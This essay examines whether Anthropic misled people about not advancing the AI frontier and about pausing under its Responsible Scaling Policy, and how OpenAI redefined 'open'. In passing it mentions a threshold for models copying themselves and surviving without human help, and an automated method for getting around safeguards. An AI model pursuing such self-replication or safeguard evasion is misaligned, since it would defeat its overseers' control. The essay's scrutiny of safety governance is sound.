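Observers should treat vagueness as stronger evidence of insincerity when the company could easily have been specific. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and insincere companies are vague 90% of the time. On a hard question, such as how to measure a capability that no model has yet, sincere companies might be vague 80% of the time, so a vague answer lowers the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 47%. On an easy question, such as whether "release" includes business partners,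 sincere companies might be vague 30% of the time, mostly through carelessness, so a vague answer lowers the probability to 25%.

By this reasoning, the words "sufficiently minimized" are weak evidence against OpenAI, because nobody could have put a number on every future risk. But a company can easily say whether it will tell the public when its leaders overrule its safety advisers, so vagueness on that point would be stronger evidence.

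## The belief that Anthropic would not advance the frontier

Before March 2024, a number of people who followed Anthropic closely, including at least one of its investors, believed that it did not intend to release models more capable than its competitors' best. Others who followed it just as closely had hardly heard of the idea. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 that month, the two groups argued about what the company had promised. Nobody could find a public statement in which it had plainly made or ruled out such a promise, although its intention would have been easy to state.

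"Advancing the frontier" can mean training a better model than anyone else has, releasing one, or publishing research that helps others build one, and a company can do one without doing all three. People in the dispute often switched between these meanings. Some also added "meaningfully", which is vague.

### Conversations in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic had probably given up a chance to be first. That sacrifice made talk of restraint easier to believe.

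In a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute the same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against racing ahead or building models much bigger than those of other organizations, and in favor of doing safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from June 2024, includes a footnote quoting Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who said the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)."

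In late October 2022 the pseudonymous writer Gwern had a long talk with Amodei about the company's plans. He described it in March 2024 in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI risk. Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but "only release access to second-best models". As he understood it, the company would wait for a competitor to release something better before catching up, so that it could stay competitive without speeding up a race.

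Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got a similar impression from Amodei. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Moskovitz thought Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The date of their conversation is unclear.

Some later reposts misattribute Gwern's passage to Moskovitz. He can't have written it, because it begins by saying that "Dustin" apparently has no objection to discussing the matter. Moskovitz's own comment is no longer online, and other people's quotations from it contain little more than the phrase about a launch.

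Both men were relying on memory. Gwern wrote about sixteen months after his conversation, when he already knew that Moskovitz had the same impression, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But Gwern's account is specific, and he was not attacking the company. He thought its first two Claude models had followed the policy he described. Those models are weak evidence for the policy, however, because a company that couldn't yet match GPT-4 would have released the same ones.

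### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

Critics most often quote a line from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This explains why Anthropic withholds papers, and it doesn't mention model releases. It also expresses a wish, which is the least firm kind of commitment.

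The next lines are more suggestive. Anthropic explained that it had held Claude back in 2022 and had begun deploying it now that the best public models were closer to it. A reader could easily infer that Anthropic would always wait until other companies had released something comparable, which is roughly what Gwern remembers hearing. But Anthropic was explaining one past decision and did not say it would decide the same way again.

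Other passages in the essay suggest that Anthropic meant to stay near the frontier. It argued that safety researchers need frontier models rather than systems far behind them. It also said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. This limit would be based on danger and would apply whether or not a competitor was ahead.

Some readers did not take *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* as a promise of restraint. When staff posted the essay for discussion, one commenter objected to "pushing frontier models as much as Anthropic is doing", and another worried that one more major organization was trying to have cutting-edge capabilities. In reply to a question about publication, an employee said that Anthropic weighed the benefit to safety against the risk of acceleration in each case.

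Anthropic was also raising money in 2023. In a leaked pitch to investors, it predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." One commenter on the Claude 3 launch quoted the pitch and concluded that Anthropic was racing.

Gwern saw no contradiction between the pitch and what he had heard. He argued that a company can train an excellent model without releasing it, and that two leading companies holding back improvements could scare off newcomers, much as Intel and AMD did in computer chips. Another commenter replied that "anyone" would naturally include OpenAI, and that investors were unlikely to invest billions in a product that would never be better than its main competitor's. Someone answered by pointing to a startup, evidently OpenAI, that had raised tens of billions while asking investors to think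 of their money as something like a donation.

Gwern's reading is possible, but most investors would probably have expected Anthropic to compete for first place. In Farrell and Gibbons's model of a speaker with two audiences, clear statements are believable because both audiences hear them. Amodei's conversations and the investor pitch were private, so neither audience could compare what it heard with what the other heard.

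In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the growth of its models to its safety measures. In it, Anthropic neither promised to stay behind competitors nor announced that an earlier policy of doing so had ended. One commenter in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* had read it as a plan to scale responsibly while remaining at or behind the frontier, but saw in hindsight that the wording also allowed Anthropic to push ahead.

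### The Claude 3 launch

Anthropic said in its March 2024 announcement that the Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Opus, was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also said it believed that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI toward good outcomes.

In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison called Claude 3's benchmark scores a big deal because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release. But Anthropic mainly compared its models with the original GPT-4. A commenter who collected the scores found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 beat Claude 3 Opus on every benchmark with scores for both. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 model. Opus may still have been ahead on GPQA, a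 set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had tested the newer GPT-4 versions on it. In another commenter's test of 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus scored 27.3.

Critics argued that either Opus was not the best model and the announcement was misleading, or it was the best and Anthropic had misled everyone who thought it would hold back. These criticisms could both be wrong if Opus led by too small a margin to "meaningfully" advance the frontier. Still, Anthropic advertised itself as leading, so it has little basis for objecting when people believe that.

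The table grades the evidence by how it reached the public. Its last column shows whether each item limits what Anthropic would release compared with competitors.

| Date | Evidence | Grade | Limit on releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anthropic keeps the first Claude for research | Written and public, from March 2023 | For that model only |
| 2022 | Amodei's podcast interview | Public, in a recorded interview | No, though he opposes racing |
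| October 2022 | Gwern's conversation with Amodei | Reported from memory in 2024 | Yes |
| Unclear | Moskovitz's impression from Amodei | Reported from memory | Yes, if "meaningful" |
| March 2023 | The "do not wish" line | Written and public | No, it concerns publishing |
| 2023 | The investor pitch | Written and private, then leaked | No |
| September 2023 | The Responsible Scaling Policy | Written and public | Only on grounds of safety |
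| March 2024 | The Claude 3 announcement | Written and public | No |

Only the two items based on memory contain a general limit on releases, so if Amodei made a commitment, he made it in conversation.

### Three accounts that defend Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, wrote that he had never got the impression that the company would not advance the state of the art. Before joining, he had understood that it would "think carefully about when to do releases" and advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He thought the Responsible Scaling Policy had since made this strategy more definite.

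In a later LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, Hubinger said he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined and never heard any of them say that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier. He could remember hearing the idea only once before Claude 3, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. He accepted that the rumor existed and attributed it to an honest miscommunication that had grown in the retelling.

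A critic replied that another Anthropic employee had confidently told him the idea was widespread in 2022, before Hubinger arrived. The critic privately sent Hubinger the exact words. Hubinger answered that the critic had misdescribed them, and that staff had been sharing general thoughts about strategy which, at least to him, were clearly not commitments. Outsiders can't see the quotation, so this exchange settles very little.

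Moskovitz and Gwern both say they talked to Amodei himself, so retelling might explain why the rumor spread, but not what the two of them reported. Hubinger's account explains their reports only if Amodei described a strategy and both of them mistook it for a policy.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, distinguished between current intentions, commitments that extreme events might override, and solemn vows. He argued that people on LessWrong tend to hear a solemn vow when a speaker means a current intention. He thought it unreasonable to treat the "do not wish" line as a serious promise, because it was an offhand remark about motives, and people often do things they say they wish they didn't have to do. He suggested that much of the belief that Anthropic would not advance the frontier might have been wishful thinking.

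One critic replied that many people had picked up the same misunderstanding from Amodei and others over several years, and that it happened to benefit Anthropic. Another said her best evidence had been employees who agreed that Anthropic had implied it would not advance the frontier, but she had not wanted to name them. Ngo said this changed his view somewhat, though he still thought an implication was much weaker than a commitment.

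Ngo is right about the published line. His argument is less convincing for Moskovitz, because a chief executive's answer to an investor who asks about the company's plans is not an offhand remark. Optimism could still have influenced how Moskovitz understood the answer, as it influenced the loyal voters in Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment.

A third account is that the restraint was real but ended. One commenter on the Claude 3 launch suggested that until mid-2022 Anthropic intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it forward much, and that this changed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had started a race. That would explain why Anthropic held back the first Claude and then told investors about a race for the best models. The dates don't match exactly, since Gwern's conversation took place in late October 2022, but that was still a month before ChatGPT came out.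 When a LessWrong user later asked employees about Moskovitz's belief, some similarly said that staying behind the frontier might have been the company's practical priority for a while, but was never an explicit policy.

### Later reports and Anthropic's own answer

In November 2025, Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, reported that Nishad Singh had come away with the same understanding as Moskovitz. Singh is a former executive at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic. Samin also reported that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to many people, including prospective employees and philanthropic investors, and that some of them now felt Amodei had gone back on it. If Samin is right about Singh, a third person connected with an investor either misunderstood Anthropic in the same way or was promised the same thing. The broader claim relies on people Samin does not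 name. Ngo criticized the post for making it hard to tell what Samin had evidence for and what he had inferred.

Anthropic did not settle the question publicly after the launch. In June 2024, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* called this disappointing, but acknowledged that Anthropic had made no "hard public commitment" and might reasonably not consider itself bound. Samin was still asking for an explanation seventeen months later.

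The closest thing to an official answer is a commenter's account of asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, the company said no and added that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. If this is accurate, Anthropic itself did not defend the release by claiming that Claude 3 was only level with GPT-4.

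Anthropic now releases models at the frontier. Claude Opus 4.8, launched in May 2026, led nearly every major benchmark, according to Tech Brew's *The underdog era*. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the strongest public models, along with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic still holds models back at times, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Its stated reason, according to Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026), was that it was waiting for better safeguards, rather than for a competitor to catch up.

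### Lying, staying silent or not knowing

A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* proposed three scenarios. In the first, staff actively spread the idea that Anthropic would not push the frontier, which the commenter called lying. In the second, staff knew that many people had this misconception and did not correct it, perhaps because it helped the company. In the third, staff had heard the idea once or twice at most and did not know that the belief was common.

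In the first scenario, staff who spread the idea while it was true were not lying, even if the plan changed later. All the scenarios can apply to the same company. Hubinger might not have known how common the belief was while Amodei knew exactly what Moskovitz thought. A company that was sincere in 2022 might also have kept quiet in 2023.

The commenter thought companies building very powerful AI should look for misconceptions, especially if they want the benefits of seeming cautious. Most companies do less than that. But the people with this misconception included an investor who had talked to the chief executive, so Anthropic could easily have learned of it.

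The five questions about a silent speaker have different answers before and after the launch.

| Question | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic know about the belief? | Open | Yes |
| Did it help cause the belief? | Probably | Probably |
| Did it gain from the belief? | Probably, but nobody knows how much | Less, because fewer people still believed it |
| Did it know that people were relying on the belief? | Open | To some extent |
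| Could it have corrected the belief cheaply? | Yes | Yes |

Amodei had the authority to correct a misreading, so the first answer depends on whether he knew how Moskovitz and Gwern had understood him. There is little doubt that he knew after the launch, because employees were debating the belief in public and, by one commenter's account, the company had answered a direct question about it.

Anthropic probably helped cause the belief, because two people trace it to Amodei, and the company's explanation for holding back Claude suggested something similar. One reader in *Anthropic AI made the right call* thought nobody should have believed it, since no commercial company with billions in investment would keep such a commitment for long. This is a fair point about 2024 but a weaker one about 2022, when Anthropic had just held back a model and the large investments had not yet arrived.

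Even a commenter who thought Anthropic's statements were not very misleading agreed that the impression had helped it among effective altruists, who include many AI safety researchers and donors. Nobody has shown how many of them took jobs at Anthropic or invested in it because of that impression. In one small example of reliance, someone asked Gwern whether he would keep sharing ideas with Anthropic, and he said he would probably stop for a while.

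Anthropic could have corrected this belief with one sentence, such as "We may release models that are better than our competitors'." If it could tell one person who asked that it had no policy against this, it could have said so publicly.

The evidence of what Amodei knew is strongest for the period after the launch, but by then the launch had largely destroyed the belief, and silence mostly left people unsure what Anthropic had once promised. Silence could have sustained a false belief earlier, between the turn of 2023 and March 2024, but the public record does not show what Amodei knew during that period or whether he wanted the belief to last. The record therefore neither establishes nor rules out deception by omission.

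It is easier to support a lesser charge, that Anthropic failed to warn people when its plans changed. If Amodei described a real intention in October 2022 and the company dropped it a few months later, nobody lied, and Anthropic may have been free to change its plans. But under Scanlon's principle of loss prevention, it should have warned anyone who stood to lose significantly by relying on what Amodei had told them, which could include an investor like Moskovitz. It is not known whether Moskovitz got such a warning. Gwern apparently did not, since he learned of the change from the argument over Claude 3.

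## The pause commitment in Anthropic's scaling policy

The belief that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier came mainly from private conversations, but the belief that it would stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind came from the Responsible Scaling Policy on its website. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so outsiders can compare what it pledged on different dates and how openly it announced each change.

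### The pledge of 2023

Version 1.0 of the policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, but deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because models that powerful were several generations away.

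Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became more capable faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. This pledge did not depend on what competitors were doing.

Anthropic kept the right to revise the policy, but its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help defend against the threat. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

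The emergency was only an example, so the board could have approved a drastic change for other reasons. But because the policy described one drastic case in detail and other changes as incremental, a reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would pause unless something close to a war happened.

### A wider exit in version 2

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and tied safeguards to capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, provided the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approved them. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally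 capable model until its security was good enough.

Anthropic's main pledge stayed firm in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The opening summaries of both call the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

A footnote added a much broader exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 1.0 had described a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe, but now an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards could be enough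 to release Anthropic from its pledge.

Anthropic did not draw attention to the competitor clause. The clause is not among the eleven items in the company's list of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of the listed changes openly loosen the policy. For example, Anthropic had originally planned to raise its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help, but under version 2.0 this ability would only prompt more testing. The list's introduction, though, describes the company as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. An engineer checking the list would have concluded that the pause pledge had not weakened.

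### The edits of 2025

On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It could therefore build an ASL-3 model before deciding how to recognize an ASL-4 one. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

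Version 2.2 of the policy, which followed on 14 May, narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The measures already made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version extended it to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that a company should not quietly weaken a requirement just before it has to meet it.

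Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be right, and Anthropic did log the change. But outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard. A company that can relax a requirement a week before it applies also has less reason to work hard to meet it.

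### What readers were told

Anthropic's staff described the policy in firm terms. Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft it, published an essay in October 2023 called *RSPs are pauses done right*, in which he presented the conditions for pausing as clear. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should push companies to write that condition into their policies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has also described assurances that Anthropic's staff gave about the policy. Outsiders cannot check what people said in conversation, but Hubinger's essay was public, and its title describes RSPs as pauses.

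The essay fairly described version 1.0, the policy in force when he wrote it. It became less accurate a year later, when Anthropic added the competitor clause, but people could still find the essay and rely on it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky conceded that the policy had seemed more binding than it was. He described the impression as one of Anthropic tying itself to the mast, like Ulysses, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for it. He also wrote that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is true of version 2 but is a generous reading of version 1.0, whose emergency clause covered a much more extreme situation than a competitor having a weaker policy.

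On the same day, Anthropic described its old policy differently in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), writing that the policy had committed it to reducing risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Karnofsky had the escape clause in mind, while the introduction describes only the main pledge. Outsiders who overlooked the escape clause were not being careless, since Anthropic's own summary also left it out.

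Some news coverage made the old pledge sound firmer than it was. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would have stopped training a model at a particular threshold unless it was certain the AI would be safe. The policy had only required safeguards that kept risks acceptable, a lower standard than certainty.

### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

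One of Anthropic's reasons was that tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, developers have more powerful models.

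This explains why Anthropic failed to persuade others better than it explains why Anthropic changed its own pledge. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, and it considered the ASL-3 measures affordable. But it lacked evidence strong enough to convince other companies and governments to act as well.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help by the time models became this capable. It wrote that governments had instead acted slowly and that politicians had begun to put competitiveness and economic growth first.

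Anthropic's other reason was that one company might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model. RAND called this level "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

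A critic could answer that the pause pledge was meant for exactly this situation. Anthropic had promised to stop if its models outgrew its safeguards, so discovering that the safeguards might be unachievable is a reason to expect a pause rather than to drop the pledge. Anthropic's case therefore depends on a further claim, made in the introduction to version 3.0, that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who made the same point to *TIME* about making unilateral commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead".

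That argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about whether Anthropic broke its promises, reports that Karnofsky, who was not at the company when it made its earlier, specific commitments, considers that strategy a mistake. His view explains the change better than new circumstances do. People who relied on the pledge trusted a commitment that one of its later editors thinks Anthropic should never have made.

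In Anthropic's favor, it changed the policy before it needed to use the exit, rather than breaking a rule and then rewriting it. It might soon have needed the exit. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company was less direct about what it was giving up. Its announcement of version 3.0 discusses the reasons for the change at length but never mentions pausing.

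### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, requires Anthropic to delay only for what it calls highly capable models, which are those that cross a threshold for automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. Whether it must delay for these models also depends on the competition.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its overall precautions match theirs.

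Suppose instead that three companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless. Anthropic has no clear lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards, so it has no duty to delay. The same is true if it cannot find out how careful its competitors are. Anthropic expects that it will often lack information and rely on its best judgment. Because both duties require clear or strong evidence, uncertainty usually leaves the company free to continue.

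| Version | Trigger | Required action | Escape clause | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Models outgrow the safeguards for their safety level | Pause scaling or delay deployment | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | The board approves changes after consulting the trust |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | A model reaches a capability threshold without the required safeguards | Use interim measures or, if these fail, withdraw the model and pause training of similar ones | Another developer passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board approving policy changes |
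| 3.0 (February 2026) | A highly capable model, if Anthropic clearly leads or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Delay development and deployment as needed | The lead disappears, or a relevant competitor lacks strong safeguards | The same two officers, plus the board and the trust if the decision depends heavily on competitors' risks |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0, and "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

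Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page listed no later version by mid-November. The sentence about strongly considering a pause dates from version 3.1, in April. Anthropic added it after readers asked for clarification, and explained that it had always been free to pause when the policy did not require it. That is true, but readers of the old policy had wanted to know when Anthropic would have to pause. A company can keep a promise to strongly consider a pause by discussing one, even if it then decides not to pause.

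### Lists, goals and reports

The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most on AI that can automate research. Under the industry recommendations, each developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its model, and should protect against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. For itself, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, and test its models' behavior systematically. These steps would not guarantee that a foreign intelligence agency couldn't steal its model.

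Anthropic commits unconditionally to maintaining its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, against the less advanced biological and chemical threats. It also kept much of the earlier policy's oversight, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, a process for employees to report violations, and board approval of changes. But it weakened its commitment to pause when safeguards are missing. Apart from clearer labeling, which Williams and Freund welcomed in their assessment for the research organization GovAI, it mostly added public reporting on its own risks and progress.

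Part of that publicity is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which the company publicly grades itself. Anthropic may change the goals, but it says it will strive not to make them easier just because it has failed to meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that found ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounty programs it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

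This goal was specific enough for the company to fail to meet it, but others were easier. The goal of launching the ambitious security projects required only that they begin. Anthropic had met it by April and replaced it with more detailed goals for carrying the projects out.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risks. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), breaks the company's case on misaligned models into eight numbered claims. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment and a section on how the assessment could be wrong.

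The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report is adequate and whether development may continue. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. The reasoning behind the old competitor clause has moved from a footnote into the ordinary decision process, where more people check it.

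Anthropic has since both strengthened and weakened these checks. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers and request reviews. In version 3.4, Anthropic committed to disclosing when it removes material from a public report. But it also narrowed the group that must see the complete version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive.

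### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended securities filing. The company based this conclusion on its forecasts for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on measurements of its existing models.

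There are two ways to meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

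In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

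The second comparison matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose progress would have fallen to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain. But the company is only matching its best earlier years, so it has not met the threshold. Anthropic settled this point in version 3.4, four months before it declared the threshold met.

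The declaration followed a borderline assessment. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. According to Zinner, METR had seen the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still thought it more likely that the models had not crossed the threshold.

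"Less than 2" accurately describes a factor of 1.97, but it would also describe 1.1. Skeptical receivers in the experiment by Deversi and colleagues would have correctly guessed that the true figure was near the less flattering end of the range. METR thought that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish this criticism before declaring the threshold that can make outside review compulsory.

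Basing the decision on expectations is reasonable because by the time tests show that progress has sped up, the research that caused it is already over. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected, and it had METR leave out forecasts that might help competitors.

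The declaration's requirements are also unclear. A model counts as highly capable if it meets this threshold, but a company can now meet it through its overall pace. The day before the filing, Anthropic judged in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". So Anthropic may have met the threshold without having a model that did. The duty to delay also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which might describe the models it expects, but that duty still depends on the competition. In the filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

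Version 2.1 also included a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which called for safeguards stronger than ASL-3. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to consider a pause, unless it used the competitor clause. Under version 3, crossing the threshold mainly triggers security projects, monitoring and reports. This weakens the pledge, but it may also make Anthropic more willing to admit that a model has crossed the threshold, because doing so no longer threatens to stop its work. Securities law gave Anthropic another reason to be frank, since a company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors.

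### A delay the policy did not clearly require

Less than three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan's headline refers to the model's release, but Anthropic postponed its training.

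Amodei did not present the delay as required by the policy, and his description of the race suggests it probably wasn't. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic does not have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait. The delay is therefore evidence that the company will sometimes slow down without a binding rule. Investors did not obviously see it as a sacrifice, since Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% after the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons.

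Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The phrase "advances the frontier" caused confusion around Claude 3, so the new rule needs to define it for outsiders to know when the 14 days apply.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In the same passage he writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This sounds firmer than anything about pausing in version 3.4, and it has no exception for competitors. But it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which an engineer deciding whether to join the company has no way to test.

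## Pledges on openness, safety reports and computing power at other companies

The dispute over Anthropic's pause pledge involved several versions of a long policy, but disputes about OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have more often centered on a single word or number, such as "open", "release" or "20%".

### "Open"

When OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, it wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Taken literally, the publishing pledge only commits OpenAI to encouraging publication, but together with the name OpenAI, it suggested that the organization would keep giving its research away.

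Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, in response to a lawsuit from Musk.

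Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of what a company's leaders were thinking. The founders knew that "open" had two meanings, privately preferred the less obvious one, and valued openness because it helped with hiring. The email still doesn't prove deception. Researchers like to publish, and in 2016 OpenAI let them, so openness could attract recruits without misleading them. Someone who joined to build a permanently open institution was mistaken about the founders' plans, but the email doesn't show whether the founders had such people in mind.

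OpenAI corrected the record in its charter of April 2018, more than two years after the email, writing that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future. Its technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, went further than the charter had suggested. The report left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. The charter had not mentioned competition as a reason to publish less. The founding statement was ambiguous, while the 2023 decision was drift from the charter, which was fairly clear. OpenAI has since become slightly more open, releasing the weights of two language models in August 2025.

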